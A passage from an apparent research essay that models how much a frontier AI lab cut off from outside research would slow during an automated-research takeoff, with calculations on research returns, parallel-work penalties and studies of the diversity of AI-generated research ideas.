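These figures depend heavily on the growth rate of 0.3, which might suit universities but not rival companies. Companies supplied 20 of the 27 borrowed techniques in Barnett's catalogue, and the leading ones have been growing about as fast as OpenAI. If outside research is three quarters company work growing at 1.15 and one quarter university work growing at 0.3, it grows at about 0.93. With half of the input from outside, $r$ is then only about 1.06, or 0.35 with fixed compute. If all outside research grew as fast as the lab's, the correction would disappear, and a modeller could include outside research in the equation's constant without making the forecast wrong.

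The illustration also can't hold for long. If the lab's research input grows at 1.15 a year and outsiders' input grows at 0.3, an outside share of 50% would fall to about 30% after a year. Total input would then be growing at about 0.9, and the same division would give an $r$ of 1.2 instead of 1.5, even if the true $r$ had not changed. The formula works only if input and software both grow at steady rates, and here the growth of input speeds up. Software progress should therefore have sped up too, but nobody has measured it well enough to tell whether it did.

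A small correction could still matter to forecasts near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in lab staff of 0.86 a year, which gives returns of 1.07. Tadepalli then varies all the inputs in a simulation, with growth in research input ranging from 0.64 to 1.15, and progress sustains its own acceleration in 49% of the runs. If half of the researchers were outsiders whose numbers grew at 0.3, research input would grow at 0.58, below that range, and the returns would be about 1.6. With the mixture of companies and universities, the returns would be closer to 1.2.

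### Two errors in opposite directions

A forecaster who leaves out outside research when estimating $r$ underestimates the feedback from software to research. If the forecaster also assumes that a lab cut off from outside research starts at the field's usual pace, the forecast begins too fast, because the lab has lost some of the research behind that pace. The two errors partly cancel, but the starting speed matters most in the early months, while $r$ matters more with every doubling.

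Suppose there is no parallel-work penalty and compute is fixed, with a weight of two thirds. In a forecast that ignores outside research, software doubles in the first month and $r$ is 0.32, so each doubling takes 64% longer than the one before. In the corrected forecast, losing outside research halves the starting speed, so the first doubling takes two months. But $r$ is 0.51, so each later doubling takes only 25% longer than the one before. The halving is an invented figure and probably too large.

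| Doublings of software | Months, ignoring outside research | Months, with both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

The corrected forecast is slower than the uncorrected one for over a year, then overtakes it. Ignoring the lost speed is the more important error when forecasting the first few months of a secret takeoff, while the error in $r$ matters more for estimating how far software could improve before progress fades.

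*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this separation between speed and feedback. It compares how much each improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the two is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next, much as an epidemic grows when its reproduction number is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, extra staff or compute speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Losing outside researchers who only add to the lab's effort would likewise slow the lab without weakening its feedback loop.

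But outsiders may also be part of the feedback loop. In a second version of Burtsev's model, one lab's improvement makes other labs more productive, and some of what they discover flows back to the first lab. Suppose two labs each have a ratio of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a ratio of 1.1, so gains grow even though neither lab could sustain them alone. If one lab seals itself off, both fall back to 0.7. An $r$ measured while labs were learning from each other may include some of this mutual help, in which case it is too high for a sealed lab.

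This matters most if several labs automate their research at about the same time. If only one does, its rivals would probably be too slow to contribute much in return before the takeoff ended. In Burtsev's model, too, the delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast gains can grow, however much research a lab does.

### Ideas that nobody has tested at scale

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge an objection to counting outside researchers at all. Researchers outside the major companies rarely have enough compute to test an idea at the scale of the largest models, so a leading lab can't know whether it will work at that scale, and most such ideas may be worth little. If the usable outside share were only 0.1, $r$ would rise from 0.96 to about 1.03, even with outside research growing at 0.3.

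Work by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports this objection. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as finding that pre-training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. An academic who tests ideas on small models would therefore see less than half of the frontier progress on a logarithmic scale.

Muon, which came from a small group, is a counterexample, but Moonshot's work to make it useful in large models counts as Moonshot's own research input. The objection also doesn't apply to developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which test their ideas on very large models.

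Those developers are companies, though, and their research probably grows at a rate closer to the leading labs' than to universities'. Outsiders with well-tested ideas therefore hardly change the estimate of $r$. The outsiders whose slow growth would raise it are mostly those whose ideas have had little testing at scale. The correction would be large only if universities and small groups supplied much of a lab's valuable research, which was true in some periods but seems unlikely for a leading lab today. A corrected value of 1.0 to 1.2, before the adjustment for compute, seems more plausible than 1.5.

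### What data would settle it

The growth of software is even less certain than the growth of research input. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, which would make the growth rate 2.3 instead of 1.1. At that rate, $r$ would be 2.0 without outside research, or 0.67 with fixed compute. Adding the invented outside half raises these to 3.2 and about 1.06, so the two changes together would put a lab with fixed compute just past the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress sustains its own acceleration. Knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%, though that figure accounts only for errors in counting a lab's own staff.

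The labs' own research input is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this makes total research input grow much faster than 1.15 a year, and software growth doesn't speed up to match, $r$ is lower than the older data suggest.

Even a precise estimate of $r$ would come from years in which a lab's staff doubled or tripled, whereas a takeoff might multiply its researchers by hundreds. Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard models are implausible at that scale, because they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results.

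Cunningham and colleagues list data that labs could publish to improve these estimates, including the training compute of models since 2024, a breakdown of staff into researchers and engineers, and spending on experiments. These data would establish a lab's own research input and its progress, but not how much of that progress came from outside research. To measure that share, a lab would have to publish where each technique in its current training recipe came from, when it adopted the technique, and how much efficiency it gained from the technique in its own large-scale tests. Yearly figures for the compute and staff of universities and open-weight developers would then show how fast outside research input had grown.

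Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments to more statistical analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Running the second experiment on a random sample of academic papers would directly measure how much untested outside ideas are worth. But it would need enough compute for a frontier-scale training run, so hardly anyone except the leading labs could run it.

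## How much slower a cut-off lab would run

Even without those data, we can calculate with simple arithmetic how much a cut-off would slow a lab for any given outside share. Davidson and Houlden did not make this calculation, but their model supplies most of the numbers.

Let the research input behind a lab's progress today be 1. A fraction $s$ comes from outside, and $1-s$ comes from the lab's own staff and compute. The speed of progress is proportional to research input raised to the power $\lambda$, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.6. Today's speed is also set to 1. Assume for now that a unit of outside research is worth the same as a unit of the lab's own. The losses would be larger if outsiders supplied ideas that the lab couldn't find by itself.

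### A cut-off today

A lab that loses all outside research keeps $1-s$ of its input, so its speed falls to $(1-s)^{0.6}$:

| Outside share, $s$ | Speed after the cut-off | Time to make a year's usual algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 13.7 months |
| 0.4 | 74% | 16.3 months |
| 0.5 | 66% | 18.2 months |
| 0.8 | 38% | 31.5 months |

A lab that loses half of its research input loses only a third of its speed, because the parallel-work penalty also works in reverse.

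This estimate uses an exponent of 0.6, whereas Davidson and Houlden use 0.3 for extra labour. Their exponent is lower because new researchers in their scenario have to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Outsiders supply finished results from experiments run on their own chips, so a lab that loses them loses both labour and experiments. If outsiders supplied only suggestions that the lab had to test itself, 0.3 would be the better exponent, and a lab with an outside share of half would keep 81% of its speed.

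### One automated lab

Now suppose that AI multiplies research input by 32. Since $32^{0.6} = 8$, this produces Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up. The multiplier of 32 is also close to the 30 implied by their equation, in which labour and compute each have a weight of one half. They multiply labour by 900 and hold compute constant, so research input rises by a factor of $\sqrt{900} = 30$.

The result depends on whose research input AI multiplies. If every lab automates and all of them share what they find, total input is 32. If one lab automates while everyone else carries on as before, and it still reads their work, its input is $32(1-s) + s$. If that lab is also cut off, its input is $32(1-s)$. With an outside share of half, the three inputs are 32, 16.5 and 16. Raising each to the power 0.6 gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

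| Outside share, $s$ | Everyone automated and sharing | One automated lab, still reading | One automated lab, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Forecasting that a single lab would run at 8 is a pooling error, because it treats outside researchers as automated when they are not. The correct figure is 5.4, even if the lab reads every paper in the world, so the drop from 8 to 5.4 is not a slowdown that any lab would experience.

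The drop from 5.4 to 5.3 is the cut-off loss, the speed the lab loses by no longer reading outside research. The loss is 1.8% if outside research made up half of the lab's input before automation, about 0.5% if it made up 20%, and about 7% if it made up 80%. It is small because automation increases the lab's own research 32-fold, which shrinks the outside share from half to 3%, or from 80% to 11%.

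After automation, nearly all of the gap between the cut-off lab's 5.3 and the pooled forecast's 8 would exist even without secrecy. The gap is easy to blame on secrecy because 5.3 is 66% of 8, and a lab cut off today would also keep 66% of its speed. Comparing a cut-off lab with the pooled forecast therefore shows a loss of a third both before and after automation, but secrecy causes the whole loss only before automation.

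The loss from being cut off is smaller when automation helps more. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up is 2 to 32. If the outside share is half, the loss is 15% at a speed-up of 2 and 0.2% at a speed-up of 32.

It also depends on the outsiders not automating their research. Suppose that rivals who supply a quarter of the lab's outside research automate at the same time as the lab and keep sharing their work. A lab that could still read that work would run at 6.1, so being cut off would slow it by 13%. If all the outsiders automated and kept sharing, being cut off would slow the lab by the full third, and the pooled forecast would be right about the lab's loss. But the leading labs already withhold most of their training methods, and they would have more reason to do so once those methods came from automated research.

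### The same curve, stretched

These are speeds at the moment automation arrives. As software then improves, the AI workforce grows and the two labs' speeds change, but the percentage gap between the pooled forecast and the cut-off lab stays the same.

To see why, write the pooled forecast as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = f(S)$$

where $f$ contains everything that determines speed at a given level of software, including the growing AI workforce and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. At the same level of software, the cut-off lab always has $1-s$ times as much research input. Its equation is therefore

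$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k \, f(S), \qquad k = (1-s)^{\lambda}$$

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the time needed to reach any level by adding up the time that each small improvement takes, which is one divided by the speed. For the cut-off lab, going from $S_0$ to $S_1$ takes

$$t_{\text{cut-off}} = \int_{S_0}^{S_1} \frac{dS}{k \, f(S)} = \frac{1}{k} \int_{S_0}^{S_1} \frac{dS}{f(S)} = \frac{t_{\text{pooled}}}{k}$$

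The constant $k$ factors out of the integral, so the lab reaches the same milestones in the same order but takes $1/k$ times as long to reach each one. The table for a cut-off today uses the same values of $1/k$. If a pooled forecast puts a takeoff at 12 months, the cut-off lab needs about 14 months with an outside share of 0.2, 16 with 0.4, 18 with 0.5 and 32 with 0.8.

Losing outside research does not change whether a takeoff accelerates or fades. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research, $r$, equal $\lambda\alpha/\beta$, and the loss alters none of those three numbers. A smaller research input lengthens every doubling time by the same proportion, so the ratio between one doubling time and the next also stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity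 when another rises by 1%. These elasticities are the same for a lab with half the input.

With Davidson and Houlden's median numbers, software first doubles in about 11 days in the pooled forecast. In the cut-off lab it takes 17 days with an outside share of 0.5 and 30 days with 0.8. In all three cases, each later doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. If $r$ stayed at 1.2, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, would take 98 days in the pooled forecast, 149 days with a share of 0.5 and 258 days with 0.8. In the full model $r$ falls as software nears its limits, but it depends on the level of software and not on the date, so being cut off lengthens the takeoff by the same factor. Davidson and Houlden likewise write that if the initial speed is twice as high, the whole takeoff happens twice as fast and the maximum pace doubles too.

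The stretch also lowers their headline probabilities. A cut-off lab makes as much progress in a year as the pooled forecast predicts for $k$ years, which is 7.9 months for an outside share of 0.5 and 4.6 months for 0.8. In their simulations, the chance of compressing at least three years of overall AI progress into a year or less was 57%, and into four months or less it was 41%. So even with an outside share of 0.8, a cut-off lab would have a little over a 41% chance of making three years' progress in one. For ten years of progress, the chance falls from 18% to slightly more than 12%. (These figures assume that $\lambda$ is 0.6 in every simulation, whereas it varies in theirs.) A large outside share makes an extreme takeoff less likely, but by much less than a 32-month timetable might suggest.

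A lab that keeps reading outside research doesn't exactly follow a stretched version of the pooled forecast, because the outside part of its input stays the same size while its own part grows. With a share of 0.5, it starts 1.8% faster than the cut-off lab, but this advantage falls to 0.2% by the time its own research has grown another tenfold. Over an 18-month takeoff, access to everything outsiders publish would save the lab at most about ten days. With a share of 0.8, access would save at most about two months of a 32-month takeoff.

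The proof requires every step of the takeoff to depend on research input, and some steps may not. A training run, for example, takes the same time however many researchers are waiting for it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't keep speeding up toward infinity unless the generation time, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks toward zero. If three months of a 12-month takeoff were spent on steps that research could not shorten, losing an outside share of half would stretch the takeoff to about 17 months instead of 18.

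The proof still holds under Davidson and Houlden's main way of handling this problem, in which labs spend some of their software gains on shorter training runs, because training time then shortens in step as progress speeds up. But in another version, they let AI's contribution build up gradually over five years as compute grows. Losing outside research would not delay that build-up, because it follows a fixed schedule.

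The proof also assumes that outsiders only add to the lab's effort. If the lab's improvements helped other labs improve, and the lab then benefited from their improvements, as in Burtsev's two-lab example, a cut-off would lower $r$ as well as lengthen the timetable.

### Whose speed-up the surveys measured

Stretching the timeline to 18 or 32 months is right only if the eightfold speed-up applies to a world where everyone's research has been automated. If it already applies to one automated company among ordinary ones, the forecaster has made no pooling error, and the only slowdown is the small loss from being cut off.

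*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports the survey that Davidson and Houlden draw on, which covered five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine 30 much faster AI copies of every person "at your company", so that the whole company was basically fully automated. They then asked about the overall pace of "frontier lab AI capabilities progress". The scenario automates one company, but the question could be about progress at all of them. The interviewers' script does not mention research done outside the company.

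The answers give a weak hint. Four of the researchers also estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and outside ideas matter less to a single project than to a company's progress as a whole. If they had allowed for outsiders who had not sped up, their figures for overall progress should have been lower than their figures for the project. They mostly weren't:

| Researcher | Own project | Overall progress over the next few years |
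|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times |

This suggests that they imagined the overall pace of progress rising with their company's, which would make a pooling correction necessary. But there are only four of them, and some gave very wide ranges. Several of the five did point out, without being asked, that the company would not be operating in isolation.

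Other sources define the speed-up more clearly. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define it as the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. They estimate 5 for an AI that matches the best human coders and 25 for one that matches the best researchers, if the AI is fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing models that companies use only internally, gives a worked example in which an AI system triples one company's rate of algorithmic progress.

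A speed-up defined like this already includes the slowing effect of outsiders who have not automated their research, so it takes more automation to achieve. Tripling the pace requires total research input to rise 6.2-fold. If outsiders initially supply half of the input and do not speed up, the company's own research has to rise 11.5-fold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the speed-up for one company, but their numbers may describe a whole field. They reach 25 partly by multiplying separate gains, such as a sevenfold gain from faster researchers and a threefold gain from having 30 times as many. None of these gains allows for outside research that stays at its old pace. They also use the five interviews, but their adjustments to those don't account for this either.

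The rest of Davidson and Houlden's evidence also applies more to the whole field than to a single lab. Their equation multiplies all the research input behind the recent pace of progress, and in one thought experiment they ask how much slower AI progress would be if frontier labs, plural, had far fewer and slower researchers.

If the eightfold speed-up does describe one company that still reads outside research, however, the lab's total input is 32, including the outside part. With an outside share of 0.5, the outside part is 0.5 and the lab's own research has grown 63-fold. Losing the outside research would reduce the input to 31.5 and the speed-up to 7.9. A 12-month takeoff would take less than a week longer, even with an outside share of 0.8.

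With an outside share of half, the stretched timetable is between 12 and 18 months, depending on what the researchers and modellers meant by a speed-up. The evidence weakly favours the upper part of that range. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a speed-up of 15, and correcting that for an outside share of half leaves 10, which is still more than the 8 they chose. But they chose the lower figure because they expected earlier AI systems to have already found the easier improvements, so using the same margin to cover the pooling error would count it twice.

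### The size of the parallel-work penalty

The stretch depends only on $s$ and $\lambda$, and the evidence for $\lambda$ is thin. Davidson and Houlden consider exponents from 0.15 to 0.6 for extra labour. If labour counts for half of research input, these exponents imply a $\lambda$ of 0.3 to 1.2. A $\lambda$ above 1 would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

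Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates allow a rough check. They guess that if every researcher at a company were already 30 times as fast, having 30 times as many researchers would make progress about three times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. A threefold gain implies an exponent of about 0.32 for labour, or 0.65 for $\lambda$, and the interval implies a $\lambda$ between 0.24 and 1.05. The central value is close to 0.6, but they based their guess on a list of ways in which extra labour might help, not on measurements.

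Changing $\lambda$ also changes how much research input an eightfold speed-up needs. With an outside share of half, the results are:

| $\lambda$ | Research input needed for an eightfold speed-up | Speed if cut off today | Automated lab, still reading | Automated lab, cut off | A 12-month takeoff becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,024 times | 81% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 14.8 months |
| 0.6 | 32 times | 66% | 5.4 | 5.3 | 18.2 months |
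| 1.0 | 8 times | 50% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 24 months |

A high $\lambda$ is worse for the cut-off lab because each unit of lost research reduces its speed more. The lab has also grown less by the time it reaches an eightfold speed-up, so outside research is still a bigger part of what it uses. With no parallel-work penalty ($\lambda = 1$), being cut off reduces an automated lab's speed by 11%, compared with 1.8% at the middle value of $\lambda$. For an outside share of 0.8, a 12-month takeoff becomes 19 months if $\lambda$ is 0.3 and 60 months if it is 1.

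Evidence from the First World War suggests a high $\lambda$, since American biochemists suffered a larger loss than even a $\lambda$ of 1 would predict. But the extra loss may come from outside ideas they couldn't replace, which is a separate problem from researchers getting in each other's way.

### A cut-off before automation

The small losses above all apply to a lab that stops reading outside research after automating its own. A lab that cuts itself off earlier loses much more, because it still depends on that outside work.

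AI already makes researchers more productive, though probably not enough to change this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report of a roughly fourfold gain from its Mythos Preview model. Both figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues find their size hard to interpret. If the fourfold figure is taken at face value as a gain in labour, it would double a lab's research input with the same compute. A lab with an outside share of half would then lose 22% of its speed in a cut-off, compared with 34% if AI gave no help.

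Even 22% is probably too low, because it applies only if no one else has such tools, and researchers at other companies and universities use AI models too. If their research speeds up as much as the lab's, the lab's outside share stays at a half and the loss stays at 34%.

The early losses also add up. Suppose that full automation is four years of algorithmic progress away at today's pace, and that compute stays fixed. While the lab makes the first year's worth, AI adds nothing to its research input. AI then doubles the lab's own input for the second year's worth, quadruples it for the third and multiplies it by eight for the fourth. Outsiders carry on at their present level and supply half of the lab's input at the start. The months needed are:

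| Progress made | Lab that keeps reading | Lab cut off from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First year's worth | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| Second | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Third | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Total | 33.2 | 43.3 |

A lab cut off from the start reaches full automation ten months late, losing six of those months during the first year's worth of progress. The total delay is under three months with an outside share of 0.2 and three years with a share of 0.8. With a share of 0.5, a lab that is cut off only after it has automated its research loses at most ten days.

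A ten-month delay would matter in a race because it is longer than the few months by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. A leader that cut itself off too early could easily lose its lead to rivals that kept reading outside research. The actual delay would be somewhat shorter, because a newly cut-off lab could still use its backlog of recent outside ideas.

The less AI speeds up research before it can do everything, the longer a cut-off lab depends on outside research and remains vulnerable. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it had come to expect smaller speed-ups along the way. A government project that had to cut itself off for security reasons years before automation would therefore have a strong incentive to keep importing papers and open models,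 even if it shared nothing itself.

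## Whether automated researchers can replace outside ideas

Losing outside research barely slows an automated lab in these calculations because they count a unit of the lab's own research as a full replacement for a unit of outside research. The argument for this is that a lab with a vast automated workforce could reinvent whatever outsiders would have supplied. To do that, it would need enough researchers to look for the missing ideas, enough compute to test them, and enough variety in its researchers' thinking to cover what people in hundreds of other organisations would have tried.

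Labour is easier to get than compute or variety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of running one of Anthropic's automated researchers at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

### Why reinvention might work

Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Moonshot's fix for Muon is a recent example from AI. If such cases are typical, a lab that misses an outsider's paper will often come up with the idea on its own a little later.

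It may not be typical of ordinary AI papers, though. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) collected about 11,600 papers published between January and August 2026 in four areas of AI research and used a language model to compare each one with the five most similar. Depending on the area, 19% to 28% of the papers addressed the same problem as another paper, but only 4% to 7% proposed the same approach. These figures leave out groups that dropped an idea because someone else published it first.

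The lab also keeps its existing papers, and many of them contain ideas that nobody has tried on large models, as was once true of Shazeer's memory-saving design. An automated workforce could reread the literature and retest whatever looked promising.

Anthropic's agents already get a lot out of old papers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude agents up to two days to fix each of ten faults in small open models, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Four other agents first surveyed the literature for each team. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used a technique that had been public since 2023.

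Human safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A second comparison is more relevant to reinvention. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The outside ideas gave the agents no measurable benefit on this kind of problem, though the people who wrote them had presumably read much of the same literature as the agents.

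### New results from AI

Mathematics has the clearest evidence that AI can make new discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI's help by mid-August. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which Claude Fable helped find a counterexample. But a mathematician can check a proof or counterexample without training a model, so these successes are only weak evidence that AI can make discoveries that depend on experiments.

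AI agents have outperformed human researchers on at least one problem in AI research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days and cost about $18,000.

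The result did not carry over to a large model. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

Labs' reports about their overall pace are mixed. In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans were still involved. Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is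 Helping Build Itself*). The two statements are compatible if AI took over work that people would otherwise have done, or if most of the benefit came after Google wrote the report. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting the new models, which gave him a reason to overstate AI's contribution.

The individual gains from AI that labs have disclosed are fairly small. Google said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made generating text more than 15% more efficient. METR looked at seven public records of algorithmic progress, including the contest to train a small language model quickly, where Muon became known. Five AI contributions to that contest accounted for a fairly small share of its total progress, and none of the seven records showed a clear acceleration. METR's researchers find this puzzling and think it plausible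 that labs are making discoveries they don't disclose.

AI can produce new research, including AI research, but by autumn 2026 there was little public sign that it had sped up a lab's progress several-fold. That is weak evidence about the kind of lab the reinvention argument concerns, which would have far better models.

### Who pays for the failed experiments

When outsiders publish an idea that works, they have usually already tested many that didn't. Suppose that outsiders run 30 experiments for every idea that works, and publish that idea along with two that look good but fail at scale. A lab that reads their papers needs three experiments to find the good idea. A lab starting from scratch, with the same success rate as the outsiders, needs 30. To find the idea with the same compute as the first lab, its researchers would have to be ten times better at choosing experiments.

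This matters less where experiments need little compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, so 150 attempts took only about 75 chip-hours. Agents can be wrong 149 times when tests are that small, but not when each test needs a large part of the lab's hardware.

Many of the most valuable ideas may need large-scale tests. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the historical gain from better algorithms came from advances that show their value only at large scale. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of top-end chips, enough to spot an idea a university would miss.

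If Josephson is right about that, a leading lab is well placed to reinvent what universities would have found, because it can run better tests. It is worse placed to replace the work of rival companies, which have thousands of chips too. Its software gains would also help less than one might expect. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not let a lab run more frontier-sized experiments, because they raise the effective size of the frontier model just as much.

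### Copies of one model

A million copies of one model may have a narrower range of ideas than a few thousand people. Zhong and colleagues ran the closest test of whether AI would come up with the same ideas as outside researchers. They gave agents based on six language models a snapshot of the literature up to the end of 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared the more than 90,000 they received with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers 26% as closely as the papers matched one another when compared by the literature they cited, and only 18% as closely when compared by their ideas.

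The agents found the problems much more often than the solutions. For example, some large models run with only part of the model in fast memory, and fetching the rest slows them down. The human researchers retrained the component that picks which parts to use, so that it would favour parts already in memory. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next. Another matched the human approach, but such matches were rare.

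As the number of proposals grew to between 3.8 and 17 times the original, enough to equal the number of human papers, the match rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. Generating more proposals may therefore not make up for losing outside researchers.

A lab's ideas can differ from outsiders' as long as they are as good. Eleven reviewers judged a sample of proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the proposals' chance of success at 50 out of 100 and the papers' at 71. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47, so most were probably weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly reports that ideas that had looked highly novel as proposals did not hold up when researchers carried them out.

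Other studies find the same narrowness with different measures. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents write about 220,000 ideas across 155 areas of science and measured how far apart the ideas within each area were. The average distance was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models from several developers would close only about a third of the gap. AI's ideas were narrower in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception.

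People and models also give different reasons for doing research. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, showed nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. The models justified 47% to 64% of their ideas by a need to connect separate lines of work, which motivated only 12% of the human papers. The researchers sorted the motives into seven kinds. By their measure of spread, the human papers were about as varied as if they had been split equally among six kinds, and the models' ideas as if they had been split equally among three or four.

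A team of agents can also converge on a few approaches as it works. Wen and colleagues found that their nine agents soon did this when nobody assigned them directions. Giving each agent a different starting point prevented this, and the team progressed much faster. So a lab can create some variety on purpose, at least while people know which directions to assign.

Variety may also matter less than these studies suggest. In the later Anthropic experiments, the agents' range of methods stayed the same or narrowed slightly while their scores kept improving. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner made agents reject any method that a model judged too familiar, the two winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the tests the agents were optimising for. On a broader audit, one did much better and the other did worse. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports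 that agents use diverse methods when they carry out whole studies.

Most of the tests of variety used small or cheap models, and the agents wrote proposals without running experiments. People publish after they have seen which ideas fail, so the human papers had an advantage. Better models might close the gap, but the evidence is mixed. The two oldest models Zhong and colleagues tested matched more human ideas than the four newer ones. GPT-5.4 was the least varied of the five models Tang and Yang used. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are both fairly strong, were the most varied of the nine models Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared.

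The history of AI gives another reason to worry about blind spots. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, when most of the field used other methods. Diffusion image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, came largely from Stanford and Berkeley while most groups were improving a rival design. But several of the biggest changes in language models since then, including the Transformer and o1, came from leading labs. A leader today probably has fewer such blind spots than the leaders of 2012, because it employs many more people and tries many more things.

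### If the lab needs outside ideas to use its own

Losing some outside ideas might slow a lab only a little, even if it could not have found them itself. Suppose its own research moves software forward at five times today's pace, and outside ideas it could never have found add another half of today's pace. Losing those ideas reduces the total from 5.5 to 5 times today's pace, or by 9%. The loss is much larger if the two kinds of research are complements, meaning that the lab's own research depends on outside ideas, as Moonshot's work on Muon depended on Jordan's.

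Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu used it for compute and labour, and the same formula can combine a lab's own research with the outside research that reaches it:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{in}}^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{out}}^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

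Both inputs are 1 today, and the equal weights correspond to an outside share of half. If $\sigma$ is infinite, $R$ is the ordinary average and the two inputs are interchangeable. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $R$ is the harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2}{1/R_{\text{in}} + 1/R_{\text{out}}}$$

Now multiply the lab's own research by 32 and leave outside research unchanged. The harmonic mean is $2/(1/32 + 1)$, or 1.9, and raising it to the power 0.6 gives a speed of 1.5. Other values of $\sigma$ give speeds between this and the interchangeable case:

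| Elasticity, $\sigma$ | Research input | Speed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 16.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
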